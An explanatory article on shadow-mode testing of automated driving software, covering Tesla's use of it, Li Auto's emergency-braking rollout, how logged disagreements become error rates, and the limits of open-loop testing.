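# Shadow mode testing in automated driving as a model for staged AI deployment

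## What is shadow mode, and what did Tesla use it for?

Shadow mode is a method of testing driving software on public roads without letting it drive. The software runs in an ordinary car, receives live camera images and sensor readings, and works out what it would do while a person drives. Suppose a driver brakes behind a delivery van that is slowing to turn. The camera images show the van, but the new braking software in the car would have held speed. The car still slows because the software cannot send commands to the brakes. The car saves a record of the disagreement, with a few seconds of video from before and after, and later sends it to the manufacturer, whose engineers can investigate why the software would not have braked.

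The operator in such a test is whoever has control while the new software runs silently, usually the human driver, though it can also be an older driver-assistance system. Actuation means letting the new software's decisions take effect, which in a car means letting them move the steering, brakes and accelerator. If the van really did require braking and the software would not have braked, that is a missed hazard (a false negative). A false activation (a false positive) is the opposite error, such as braking hard on an empty road because of the shadow under a bridge. Shadow mode is normally one part of staged deployment, in which a system is given authority in steps, each conditional on evidence from the step before. German automotive researchers, including a group in Darmstadt, call the same method silent testing.

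"Shadow driving" can mean nearly the opposite of shadow mode. DeKort (2019), in *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!*, attacked the practice of having a human sit in the driver's seat, let go of the wheel, and supervise while the software under test drives. DeKort worried that developers count on the human to react fast enough when something goes wrong. That worry does not apply to shadow mode as Tesla and most carmakers use the term, because the silent software does not control the car.

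### From Musk's announcement to the California letters

The term became widely known through Tesla. In October 2016 the company announced that all its new cars would carry the hardware for full self-driving, although the software was not yet ready to use it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told reporters that in the meantime the system would run in shadow mode. According to The Verge's report, *Tesla’s new Autopilot will run in ‘shadow mode’* (2016), Tesla would gather statistics on false positives and false negatives, and could check whether the software would have avoided real crashes or caused others. Musk expected the totals to show "a material improvement in the accident rate over manually driven cars", and thought regulators would then be comfortable approving the system.

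So the first public purpose of shadow mode was to prove safety to outsiders. The timing made that attractive. Chapman (2016), in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*, noted that two fatal crashes that year had raised questions about Autopilot, Tesla's existing driver-assistance system, and that the US government had published a framework for self-driving cars only the month before. Musk wanted statistically significant data before Tesla let the software act. That same month, according to ClimateWire, he estimated that a strong statistical argument would require about six billion miles, though that estimate was for miles driven with the software in control.

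Tesla's use of shadow mode over the next year was more modest. In January 2017 about 1,000 cars received an active version of the new Autopilot, which at first could steer and keep its distance only at low speed. The rest of the cars with the new hardware then got the same update in what Musk called "non-actuating mode". Electrek (2017), a news site that covers electric cars, reproduced Musk's message about the next step: "If looks good, actuation by end of week." Running software silently across a fleet for a few days can expose faults that occur daily, but it cannot measure an accident rate. Musk did not claim that it would, and the stated aim was to assess reliability.

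The best-documented case came that September. Some new owners learned that their automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision looks imminent, did not work yet. Tesla had made small hardware changes to cars built since late July and wanted to test them in real driving before it let the system brake. A spokeswoman told Consumer Reports that the braking would meanwhile be in shadow mode and would "register how the feature would perform if it were activated". Collision warnings and the other Autopilot features stayed on. Electrek's *Tesla adds ‘calibration period’ for vehicles with new ‘Autopilot 2.5 hardware’* explained that Tesla was cautious because braking a fraction of a second sooner can save a life, but a false activation can be just as dangerous as the crash it is meant to prevent. Tesla expected to keep the braking in shadow mode for three to six weeks.

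Tesla then released automatic emergency braking in stages. The feature first worked only up to 50 mph, and an update later that month raised the limit to 90 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla releases new update to enable full speed automatic emergency braking*. Cars with the previous generation of hardware had started with a 28 mph limit and got full-speed braking about two months later. The feature protected nobody while it was in shadow mode, though Tesla had sold the newer cars with it as standard equipment. Consumer Reports noted that buyers of cars built after October 2016 had waited until July 2017 for a fully working version.

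By early 2018 Tesla was also citing shadow mode to a regulator. California requires companies with permits to test autonomous vehicles to report each year on disengagements, when the autonomous mode stops driving and a human takes over. Tesla had none to report for the 2017 reporting year because it had not tested any car in autonomous mode on the state's public roads. In its letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted at length, Tesla instead cited hundreds of thousands of customer-owned cars in which "features run in the background without actuating vehicle controls". Tesla wrote that this fleet let it use billions of miles of real-world driving data and compare its self-driving features with both the existing Autopilot and how people drive.

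Those billions are miles that customers drove in cars able to send data back. Tesla did not say over how many of them any particular feature had run silently, or how often that feature would have been wrong. It did not have to disclose this. Under California law, a car is not driving autonomously while its driver is in control, whatever software is running in the background, so shadow testing generates no disengagements and no public record of errors. Two rivals that tested self-driving cars on the state's roads, Waymo and GM Cruise, reported hundreds of thousands of autonomous miles under the same rules. Electrek called Tesla's programme more opaque than theirs, which seems fair, although a count of disengagements is a crude measure of safety.

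In its letter for 2018, Tesla again reported no autonomous miles, according to Electrek's *Tesla reports no autonomous miles in California again*. In its letter for 2019, it reported one demonstration run by one car on a 12.2-mile route around its Palo Alto headquarters and, according to Electrek, again named shadow mode as a main way of testing.

### Three steps to release

Tesla gave its fullest public account of how shadow mode fitted into its engineering at Autonomy Day, an investor event on 22 April 2019. Stuart Bowers, then vice-president of engineering, said that a new feature first runs in shadow mode, then is allowed to act in a limited group of cars, and finally goes to the whole fleet. The two 2017 releases had already roughly followed these steps, with 1,000 active cars in one case and a 50 mph cap in the other, though the shadow and limited stages overlapped in January 2017.

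In this sequence, shadow data only has to justify a small release. That release then provides evidence of what happens when the software's decisions take effect, which silent running cannot provide.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on AI, gave an example at the same event. Tesla had trained a neural network to predict when a car in the next lane was about to cut in. The network made its predictions silently while the customer drove, and a few seconds later the car's own recording showed whether the other vehicle had moved over. Tesla used both missed cut-ins and false alarms for further training. It had switched the feature on about three months before the event, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. The test compared each prediction with what the other car then did, not with the driver's behaviour, which makes it a much cleaner check than comparing when the software and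 the driver would have braked.

CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* says its writer had spent years asking experts how much Tesla relied on shadow mode, and none of them knew. At Autonomy Day, Musk answered that the network learns both when Autopilot is on and when it is off.

Musk also said that Tesla would have all the features for full self-driving in place in 2019, that by about the second quarter of 2020 it would be confident that people need not watch the road, and that some regulators would agree by the end of that year. Those dates passed without driverless Teslas. StationLM's *Tesla's Q1 2026 Earnings Call* records Tesla's concession that Hardware 3, the generation of car computer it had presented at Autonomy Day, cannot support unsupervised driving.

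### Testing a feature and collecting data

The cut-in example combines two uses of shadow mode. The first is validation, which means running a finished or nearly finished feature silently to decide whether to release it. The second is data collection, in which the silent software helps engineers find moments worth adding to the training set. Su, who interviewed managers and engineers at Chinese carmakers and self-driving companies for the site 42HOW, found that many of them took shadow mode to mean only comparing the software's decisions with the driver's and uploading the scene whenever the two differed. Cui Dixiao, a chief scientist Su interviewed, objected that shadow mode is also used to check whether new functions work properly or have side effects.

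Karpathy described in detail how Tesla used shadow mode to collect data in a talk at a computer vision conference in June 2021. Tesla was then removing radar from its cars and needed a network that could judge distance and speed from cameras alone. According to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21*, engineers deployed the network silently in customers' cars and observed its predictions. They adjusted the triggers, the rules that decide which moments a car records and sends for review. They then turned wrong predictions into new tests for the software, added similar examples to the dataset, retrained the network and repeated the process.

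Tesla had 221 such triggers. Some fired when the camera and radar disagreed about an object, others when the network's outline of a vehicle jittered from frame to frame. Others fired in situations that engineers expected to be hard, such as entering a tunnel or following a car with something on its roof. Many did not depend on the driver's behaviour. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that Tesla compared the silent network with the older network, the radar and the driver. Karpathy thought it would be very difficult to generate the triggers automatically, because general rules would miss the particular ways in which the network fails. Yoney (2021), in *Watch Tesla Vision Development Explained By Company's AI Guru*, adds that the shadow program could also run while Autopilot was driving, when the operator was partly software.

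Tesla repeated this loop seven times. The resulting dataset held one million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects, 1.5 petabytes in all. The videos total about 2,800 hours, a tiny fraction of what the fleet drove, because Tesla designed the triggers to discard ordinary driving and keep what looked odd.

For the same reason, such a dataset cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Validation also has to count the uneventful miles, because a hundred false activations over a thousand miles is a far higher rate than a hundred over a hundred million. The seven rounds suggest that Tesla's engineers kept finding errors worth correcting, but do not show how often the final network was wrong on an average trip.

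Tesla did use shadow mode for validation in the same project. According to notes that Ivanov, a viewer, took on a talk by Karpathy, the software ran for 1,000 years of driving in shadow mode and ten years in real use. At an average of 30 mph, 1,000 years of continuous driving is about 260 million miles, which is a large test but less than a twentieth of the distance Musk had named in 2016.

### The comparison with human drivers

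Ten years after Musk's announcement, there is no sign that Tesla ever published the statistical comparison it had promised between the accidents its silent software would have avoided and those it would have caused. Tesla did publish regular safety updates, such as the one in CleanTechnica's *How Tesla Will Roll Out Full Self Driving, + Q3 Safety Update* (2019), which compared accident rates with and without Autopilot engaged. With Autopilot engaged, the software acts under human supervision, and drivers choose when to switch it on, often on motorways, where accidents per mile are rarer anyway. The updates therefore don't show whether the software alone would have driven more safely than those drivers on the same trips, which Musk had said shadow data would show.

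Tesla's more recent case for its software rests on miles driven with no supervisor in the car. In July 2026, its director of autonomous driving software cited more than 380,000 such miles without a major accident, according to Sina Finance's *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript* (2026). The total had passed one million by early September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Waymo's lead at 200 million miles. After Tesla opened service in Fort Worth on 2 November, it offered rides without safety staff in seven cities, all in Texas and Florida, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Tesla also hoped to deliver its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, to private buyers by the end of the year, but Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, pointed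 out that they would not yet be able to use it.

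## How are logged disagreements turned into evidence?

Driving software and human drivers disagree constantly, but most of their disagreements, such as one braking half a second earlier or keeping a little further from the kerb, have no bearing on safety. Three months before Tesla announced shadow mode, Templeton (2016), a consultant on self-driving cars, described the same kind of test in *Should Tesla disable your Autopilot if you’re not diligent?*. He thought it would be easy to run and at least as safe as ordinary driving, but warned that "the hard part is pulling out useful information". Engineers would need tools to pick out the few differences worth their time, which they could then re-run in a simulator. He thought a case was probably worth examining if the driver suddenly braked or swerved and the software would not have done so.

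Templeton's example would reveal possible missed hazards. A test also has to catch false activations. In both cases, engineers have to decide whether the driver or the software was right and work out how often the software was wrong.

### From a log to an error rate

A validation test starts with a fixed version of the software, because an error rate describes only the version that produced it. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, a review from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly. If engineers correct a fault halfway through the test, they cannot simply add the kilometres driven before the correction to those driven after it. They can replay recorded sensor data through the new version, which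 is common practice in the industry, but they need recordings of whole drives, because short clips of the old version's errors can show only whether the new version still makes them and would miss any new errors elsewhere.

*From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes triggers that apply a fixed rule to a raw signal from those that respond to what is in the scene and those that fire when behaviour departs from what was expected. It gives shadow mode as an example of the last. It also proposes that cars compare each scene with the data already collected and keep whatever the dataset lacks. That makes sense for training, but it would make an error count unreliable, since the same mistake might trigger a recording in March and not in June.

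For emergency braking, the most useful trigger is the software's decision to brake. If the car records every such decision, the log contains every false activation. Hazards that the software misses need other triggers, such as hard braking by the driver, a swerve or a signal from the impact sensors. Some missed hazards will still go unrecorded. For example, if neither the driver nor the software reacts to a child at the kerb, and the child happens to stop, nothing triggers a recording.

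Each recording should include the seconds of video around the event and what the software had detected and predicted. Reviewers need the detections and predictions because software can be right by accident. It might call for braking because of an object that does not exist when the traffic happens to look dangerous, and a reviewer who sees only the traffic would approve. The car also has to report the total distance it drove with the software running.

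The manufacturer can then compare the error rate with a threshold, which it should have set before the test. Betschinske and colleagues work through an example from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken. In the example, an emergency braking system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Traffic statistics give the average distance between such collisions, which is the distance all vehicles drive in a year divided by the number of collisions. This benchmark is strict in one respect, because most needless braking does not end in a crash. If only one false activation in ten would cause harm, the acceptable rate of false activations is ten times higher, but the manufacturer has to justify the one-in-ten estimate.

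A test result is much weaker evidence if the threshold was chosen afterwards or the test continued until the result looked good. In the simplest version of the test, the software passes only if it completes a set distance without a false activation. Testers may not respond to a false activation by driving further to lower the error rate, because that would give a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

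### Li Auto's emergency braking

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto followed much of this procedure in a recent deployment. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Li Auto employees, describes a neural network that estimates the risk of a collision from the recent movements of the car and nearby road users. The network brakes when the estimate passes a threshold.

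Li Auto first tested candidate networks in a simulator, using 2,000 recorded accidents and 6,000 harmless scenes that might trigger unnecessary braking. In the accident scenes, a network received full marks for preventing the collision and partial credit for slowing the car before impact. A version trained on 100 million unlabelled samples scored 67.8 out of 100, against 47.5 for Li Auto's existing hand-written rules. On the harmless scenes, it scored 97.7 against 96.2. Li Auto then trained the final network on a billion samples and tested it on a track, where a driver approached a dummy motorcycle without braking.

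The network went into customers' cars only after that, and it ran in shadow mode for the first 10 million km. Li Auto's staff reviewed every moment when it would have braked, and a team of braking experts independently checked each verdict. They found more than 100 correct activations for every false one. Li Auto then enabled braking, and its cars drove more than a billion km in six months. The distance driven per accident was 35% higher than with the older rule-based system, which means about 26% fewer accidents per km.

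The ratio of 100 to 1 means that about 99% of the network's decisions to brake were correct, a share statisticians call precision. This is encouraging for a system whose mistakes can cause a rear-end collision, but it does not give the number of false activations per kilometre, because the paper leaves out the counts. With the same ratio, the network could have made one false activation in the whole 10 million km test (out of 101 decisions to brake) or one every 100,000 km (100 out of 10,100). A reader can work out only that there were more than 100 correct activations, or at least one per 100,000 km. Wang and colleagues call the review a safety gate, but they do not state what result the network needed to pass it.

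Precision also leaves out missed hazards. The reviewers looked at moments when the network would have braked, so they never saw the hazards it ignored. A network that reacted only to the most obvious dangers could reach 99% precision and miss nearly everything else. The simulator gives some idea of how often the network missed hazards. A score of 67.8 means that a collision still occurred in at least 32% of the accident scenes, although braking could not have prevented all of those collisions. The final network did better than the version with that score.

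Simulation can measure both false alarms and misses because the engineers know how each scene would have ended. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports such a test of a last-resort braking system, with road users crossing the car's path. The system braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 harmless cases, or 1.1%. It braked in 26,276 of the 34,663 cases in which braking could have prevented a collision, missing almost a quarter. Across both groups, 97% of its decisions to brake were correct. The designers accepted the misses to keep false alarms rare, since they expected the main driving system to deal with most crossings first. A shadow-mode review that looked only at activations would have shown that 97% were correct but would not have detected any of the misses.

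The 35% gain is in some ways better evidence, because it comes from cars in which the network could act. Li Auto counted accidents from customers' reports and impact sensors. But the paper gives only the relative improvement, citing a compliance review. It also does not explain how the company made sure the two systems faced similar roads, seasons and drivers, so some of the gain could come from differences between the groups of cars.

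The shadow phase also covered much less distance than the later deployment, which averaged about 5.5 million km a day. At that pace, the fleet would cover the shadow phase's 10 million km in about two days, though Li Auto may have used fewer cars over a longer period.

### Who decides whether braking was needed?

Li Auto's ratio depends on its reviewers' verdicts. Suppose they examined 1,010 activations and called ten false. If they had wrongly approved 2% of the other 1,000, the true number of false activations would be 30, and the ratio would fall from 100:1 to about 33:1. The paper does not report how often the two sets of reviewers agreed.

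Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, measured agreement in a similar task. They ran a simple emergency-braking program on drone recordings of real traffic, mostly at intersections and roundabouts, and collected the moments when it would have braked. Removing incomplete and faulty recordings left 204 events. Three people with automotive engineering backgrounds watched replays from above and rated whether each activation was correct on a five-point scale.

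All three labellers gave the same answer in 73.0% of cases. Some of that agreement could be chance, because most of the activations were plainly false, and people who mostly choose the same answer will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, and on a scale like this one, large differences between ratings lower it more than small ones. The labellers' alpha was 0.697, so their disagreement was about 30% of what chance would have produced. Researchers usually regard 0.67 to 0.80 as acceptable and anything above 0.80 as strong.

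Some of the disagreement was mild, such as "somewhat agree" against "strongly agree". The labellers also had no view from the driver's seat, and reviewers with camera footage would probably agree more often. But they would still need a definition of "needed", and Betschinske and Peters found three in use. Braking may count as needed if the driver would have wanted it, if the situation was dangerous by some measure, or if there would otherwise have been a collision. When a car passes 30 cm from a cyclist, braking was needed under the second definition and perhaps the first, but not the third.

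They chose the third and wrote a rule to apply it. The driver in the recording may have braked and prevented the collision that the software predicted, so the rule reconstructs the drive without the braking. The car follows its recorded path, but from the moment of the software's prediction its acceleration stays constant. The other road user moves as recorded. If the outlines of the two overlap within the few seconds covered by the prediction, the activation was correct. Otherwise it was false.

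For example, a car might be travelling at a steady 15 metres per second, 30 metres behind a van. The software would have braked, and a moment later the driver did. Without braking, the car would have covered 45 metres in three seconds. If the recording shows that the van moved only 12 metres in that time, the car would have hit it, and the activation counts as correct. If the van had turned off the road by then, the activation counts as false, even if the situation looked dangerous.

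The rule classed 36 of the 204 activations as correct and 168 as false. On average, the labellers' ratings were closer to the rule's classifications than to one another's. When labellers doubted a "correct" classification, it was usually because the driver would have needed only a trivial change of speed to avoid the collision. In 18 of the 36 cases, a change in acceleration of well under 1 metre per second squared would have been enough. The "false" classifications they doubted all involved narrow passes, often of pedestrians or cyclists. Betschinske and Peters recommend using the rule to check human reviewers' work, but advise against replacing the reviewers with it for now.

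The reconstruction also rests on the assumptions that the driver would not have steered away and that the other road user would not have reacted. These are reasonable over a few seconds, but nobody can verify them for a particular event. The same method could also show whether a possible missed hazard was real, meaning that a driver who braked when the software did not activate had avoided a collision, but the study covered only activations.

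### How many kilometres are enough?

Even if the reviewers are always right and the software completes its test without a false activation, its true rate of false activations could still be above zero. By the rule of three, if no event occurs in n kilometres, the rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because, if events occur independently at a rate of r per kilometre, the probability of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3.

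Ten million kilometres without a false activation put the upper limit on the rate at 0.3 per million km, or one in about 3.3 million km. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without one. At the upper limit, one driver might never experience a false activation in a lifetime, but a fleet that drives 5.5 million km a day could have one or two every day.

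Betschinske and colleagues give a general formula for calculating the length of the test in advance. The required distance is −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate of false activations, where α is the chance of passing a system whose rate is just above the acceptable one. If the threshold is one false activation per 2 million km, the test takes 6 million km at 95% confidence and 9.2 million km at 99%. ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level, and its example uses 67%, which would shorten the test to 2.2 million km. A manufacturer can also decide in advance to tolerate one false activation, but the test then takes about 9.5 million km at 95% confidence.

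All these figures assume that errors are independent and that the test resembles later use, but either assumption may be wrong. If the shadow of one bridge causes a false activation, every commuter who crosses that bridge may add one to the log each morning. A test over 10 million km of dry motorway would reveal little about how the software performs in snow.

Deaths are so rare that the same arithmetic gives much larger distances. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths did occur, estimating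 a rate like the human one to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same cars 400 years.

Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. The rule of three supports this for deaths, since 10 million miles without one would leave an upper limit on the death rate about 27 times the human rate. Injuries are far more common, so about 4 million injury-free miles would bring the upper limit on the injury rate down to the human rate. Schneier was still quoting the RAND argument in December 2025, when he weighed the case for driverless cars in *AI vs. Human Drivers*.

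A carmaker with a large customer fleet can accumulate miles faster than the test fleets of 2016 could. Li Auto's cars would cover 275 million miles in about 80 days. But Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires miles that the software drove. In shadow mode a person is driving, so 275 million miles without a death would be evidence about the drivers' safety rather than the software's.

Silent tests are better suited to errors that the software makes often enough to count. Betschinske and colleagues describe a way to use such errors to estimate how often an emergency braking system would brake by mistake. The software has to predict a collision before it brakes, and it makes many false predictions that never lead to braking. Engineers can measure the rate of false predictions over a fairly short distance and multiply it by the share that would have led to braking. However, estimating that share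 also takes a lot of driving. Data from an older model could help, but only if the manufacturer can show that the new system makes the same kinds of false predictions on that data.

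## What can a system that never acts not show?

Reviewers can judge an emergency braking decision from a few seconds of video because the event is brief. Software that steers and sets the speed for a whole journey is harder to judge, because each of its decisions would change the situation it faces next. In shadow mode, the human driver's decisions change the situation instead.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the human holds that speed while the software would brake at 4 metres per second squared. After two seconds the real car has covered 40 metres. If the software had been driving, the car would have covered 32 metres and slowed to 12 metres per second, so it would be 8 metres further back and 8 metres per second slower. But the sensors still measure what is around the real car, so the software makes its next decision from a position it would not have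 been in. The distance between the two positions grows with the square of the time, from 2 metres after one second to 18 after three and 50 after five, when the software would have brought the car to a stop.

Other drivers in the recording reacted to what the human driver did. A car might have been following 15 metres behind at the same speed when the software would have braked and the human did not. If the following driver had not responded to the software's braking, the gap would have shrunk to 7 metres after two seconds, and the cars would have been less than a second from colliding. A real driver would probably have braked, but the one in the recording had no reason to. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the recording whether the software would have caused a rear-end collision.

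Shadow mode is an open-loop test, meaning the software's decisions do not affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the software has to deal with the results of its decisions. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of training methods, lists three things that open-loop tests cannot measure: the build-up of small errors, interaction with other road users, and recovery from mistakes. Software that steers slightly too far towards the kerb might leave the road within seconds, but in shadow mode the driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the error never builds up.

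Drivers also avoid some dangerous situations altogether. *The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) warns that data from human-driven vehicles lacks situations that people know to avoid but an autonomous system might not. If every driver slows down well before a school gate, nobody learns what the software would do if it arrived there too fast.

The driver also copes with faults in the car itself. In *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, Koopman, Kane and Black list examples such as brakes that respond late, uncommanded acceleration and headlights that fail. Without a driver, the software has to manage these faults. A silent test doesn't exercise this ability, because the software never uses the brakes.

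### A virtual car beside the real one

Researchers in Darmstadt have tried to reduce the open-loop problem by giving the software a simulated car to drive, which runs in parallel with the real one. They call the method Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO). *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, a doctoral thesis by Wang (2021), describes it.

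The sensors measure where objects are relative to the real car, so once the two cars separate, those measurements are wrong for the virtual one. VAAFO corrects them with a coordinate transformation. In the example above, a van 20 metres ahead of the real car after two seconds would be 28 metres ahead of the virtual car. If the van were also travelling at 20 metres per second, it would be pulling away from the virtual car at 8 metres per second. The software then uses those figures to make its next decision.

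The correction becomes less reliable as the cars move apart. A parked lorry may hide from the real car a pedestrian whom the virtual car's sensors would have detected, and no transformation can restore an object that the real sensors missed. Wang therefore gives virtual cars a limited lifetime and a birth cycle, which sets how often a new one starts. With a lifetime of four seconds and a new car every second, four virtual cars would be running at once, and each could drift from the real car for at most four seconds. But a short lifetime hides any error that takes longer to develop.

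The virtual car also allows recordings to be triggered when its situation becomes dangerous, as well as when it disagrees with the driver. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) bases its triggers on a new criticality index, which measures how dangerous the virtual car's situation has become. *Verification and validation*, a web page about the same line of research, describes a criticality measure based on acceleration that takes several evasive manoeuvres into account. The general idea is that a situation is more critical the harder a car would have to brake or swerve to escape. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second has to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared if it starts 20 metres away, but at 6.25, an emergency stop, if it starts 8 metres away.

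Wang, Storms and Winner demonstrated the method on two simulated cases and one real one, and reported that the triggers could find critical scenarios while the car was driving. Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, then tested a lane-marking detection program on images altered to mislead it, and found cases where it failed. They also staged pedestrian crossings of varying danger in field experiments, running several virtual cars at once from different starting states. This exposed unsafe scenarios, particularly ones prone to false detections of objects. Using different starting states also helps with the school-gate problem, because one virtual car can approach faster than the human did.

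These demonstrations make a good case for using VAAFO to find faults, but there are far too few of them to establish how often a virtual car's record would match the software's behavior when it controls a real car. Wang's thesis treats the method's coverage and where it applies as research questions, and proposes using it alongside other ways of validating automated vehicles.

Moving the objects also does not change how people behave. The driver following 15 metres behind still reacts to the real car, even when the virtual one has braked. *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation* (Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to simulate the missing reactions. The method combines the sensor data into a model of the scene and infers each nearby driver's intention, such as changing lanes, from what the driver did next. In a simulation that starts from the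 real scene, the software controls its own car, and the simulated drivers pursue their inferred intentions while reacting to it. Engineers check the outcome for errors and count the distance driven safely. The paper presents results for identifying intentions and assessing danger. The distance counted would depend on how realistically the simulated drivers behave, which becomes harder to check the further the simulation departs from the recording.

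### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

Researchers can measure how much the open loop matters by scoring the same driving software in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The open-loop tests mostly use recorded drives instead of live ones, but as in shadow mode, the software's plans do not move the car. A common score is the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took, so a low score means the software agrees closely with the driver.

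Codevilla and colleagues noted in 2018 that offline results for camera-based driving models may not explain how well the models drive, according to *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026). In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between distance from the human's path and the quality of closed-loop driving. In a competition that year, the entry ranked first in open-loop testing drove poorly when its decisions took effect. Another group then showed that a small network could match the best open-loop results on a popular dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or traffic. Its output was usually close to what the driver did because most cars continue much as they were going.

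*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Bosch's research centre in China, gathered published results for newer systems. Its closed-loop measure was the driving score in Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes on which other road users react to the car. The score combines how much of each route the car completes with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

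The study compared the driving scores of seven systems with their distances from the human's path. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are exactly reversed and around 0 when they are unrelated. If a smaller distance perfectly predicted better driving, the correlation would be −1. The study reports −0.36, which could easily be chance with only seven systems, but the seven pairs of figures it prints give about −0.14. The system closest to the human's path had the second-worst driving score.

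A different open-loop score matched the driving score much more closely. NAVSIM, another benchmark, checks what would happen if the car followed its planned path for four seconds while everyone else moved as recorded. A plan that causes a collision or leaves the road loses most or all of its marks. Otherwise the score depends on the safety margin, comfort and how much progress the car makes. Across eight systems, the correlation between this score and the driving score was 0.90.

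| Open-loop measure | Systems compared | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human's path | 7 | −0.36 as reported (−1 would be perfect) |
| Full NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress alone | 8 | 0.83 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions alone | 8 | 0.45 |

For shadow mode, this suggests that engineers should ask what would have happened if the car had followed the software's plan, and give less weight to how closely the plan matched what the driver did. But even with a correlation of 0.90, some systems were still in the wrong order. SafeDrive had the best collision record of the eight in NAVSIM, but came third on the full NAVSIM score and fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, since Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that the version of the scoring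 they used for these eight systems reports slowness separately.

They also suggest that small errors compound over time. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses almost nothing in NAVSIM, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. Their correlations are consistent with this but do not test it.

Eight systems are a small sample, and repeat runs of the same system can differ by about five points, enough to reverse the order of some adjacent systems in the ranking. Closed-loop tests also have limits, since safety confines them to simulators. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a study of pitfalls in Bench2Drive, questions whether a comfort check designed for another kind of test measures the same thing in a closed-loop test.

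How well open-loop error predicts closed-loop failures also depends on which systems researchers compare. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite work by Waymo showing that, within one family of models, the two follow a regular mathematical relationship as the models receive more data and computing power. The relationship does not hold between families. A carmaker may therefore learn more from open-loop scores when it compares successive versions of one design than when it replaces the design.

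Harder scenes may help too. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which recreated real traffic in a simulator, the model whose path was furthest from the human's also drove worst in closed-loop tests, although other models ranked differently on the two measures. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls NAVSIM-style scores "proxy evidence" and recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in which other road users react.

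### Errors that the driver shares

The same survey notes that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives to the driver's choice, such as waiting behind a cyclist the driver passed. Reviewers can correct this because the disagreement between system and driver is recorded.

Mistakes that the driver and the software both make are harder to find. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 hazards, of which drivers miss 100 and the software misses 200. If the misses were independent, both would miss only about two hazards. But low sun and dark clothing make pedestrians hard for both people and cameras to detect. If they shared 50 misses, a log of disagreements would omit 50 of the software's 200 errors, and those would be the hazards that the driver missed too.

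Some scoring rules are designed to exclude faults that the software shares with the human driver. Wang, Jiang and colleagues report that the extended NAVSIM score does not penalise the software for breaking a rule if the driver broke it too. This makes sense when both cross a lane marking to get around a parked van, but less sense when both drive through a red light.

One answer is to judge the software against a better standard than the actual driver's behaviour. *Verification and validation* describes such a standard, a model of a careful and competent driver. The automated vehicle is at fault if it crashes in a scenario where the model would not, whatever the real driver did. The collision rule from the Darmstadt labelling study also does not depend on the driver's judgment, and a trigger based on criticality can fire even when the driver and software agree.

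These standards still depend on an accurate account of the scene. If the software's cameras miss a pedestrian, a danger measure calculated from the same detections will leave out the pedestrian too. A separate sensor can help, as can reviewing a random sample of drives in which no trigger fired. But reviewers would have to go through many drives to find a rare error, since nearly all of the sample will be uneventful.

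### Severe events stay rare

Rare events remain a problem even with large fleets. At the American death rate, a billion kilometres of driving would involve about seven deaths. Engineers could examine whether the silent software would have prevented those deaths, but they would have no record of any fatal crashes it would have caused, because those crashes never happened.

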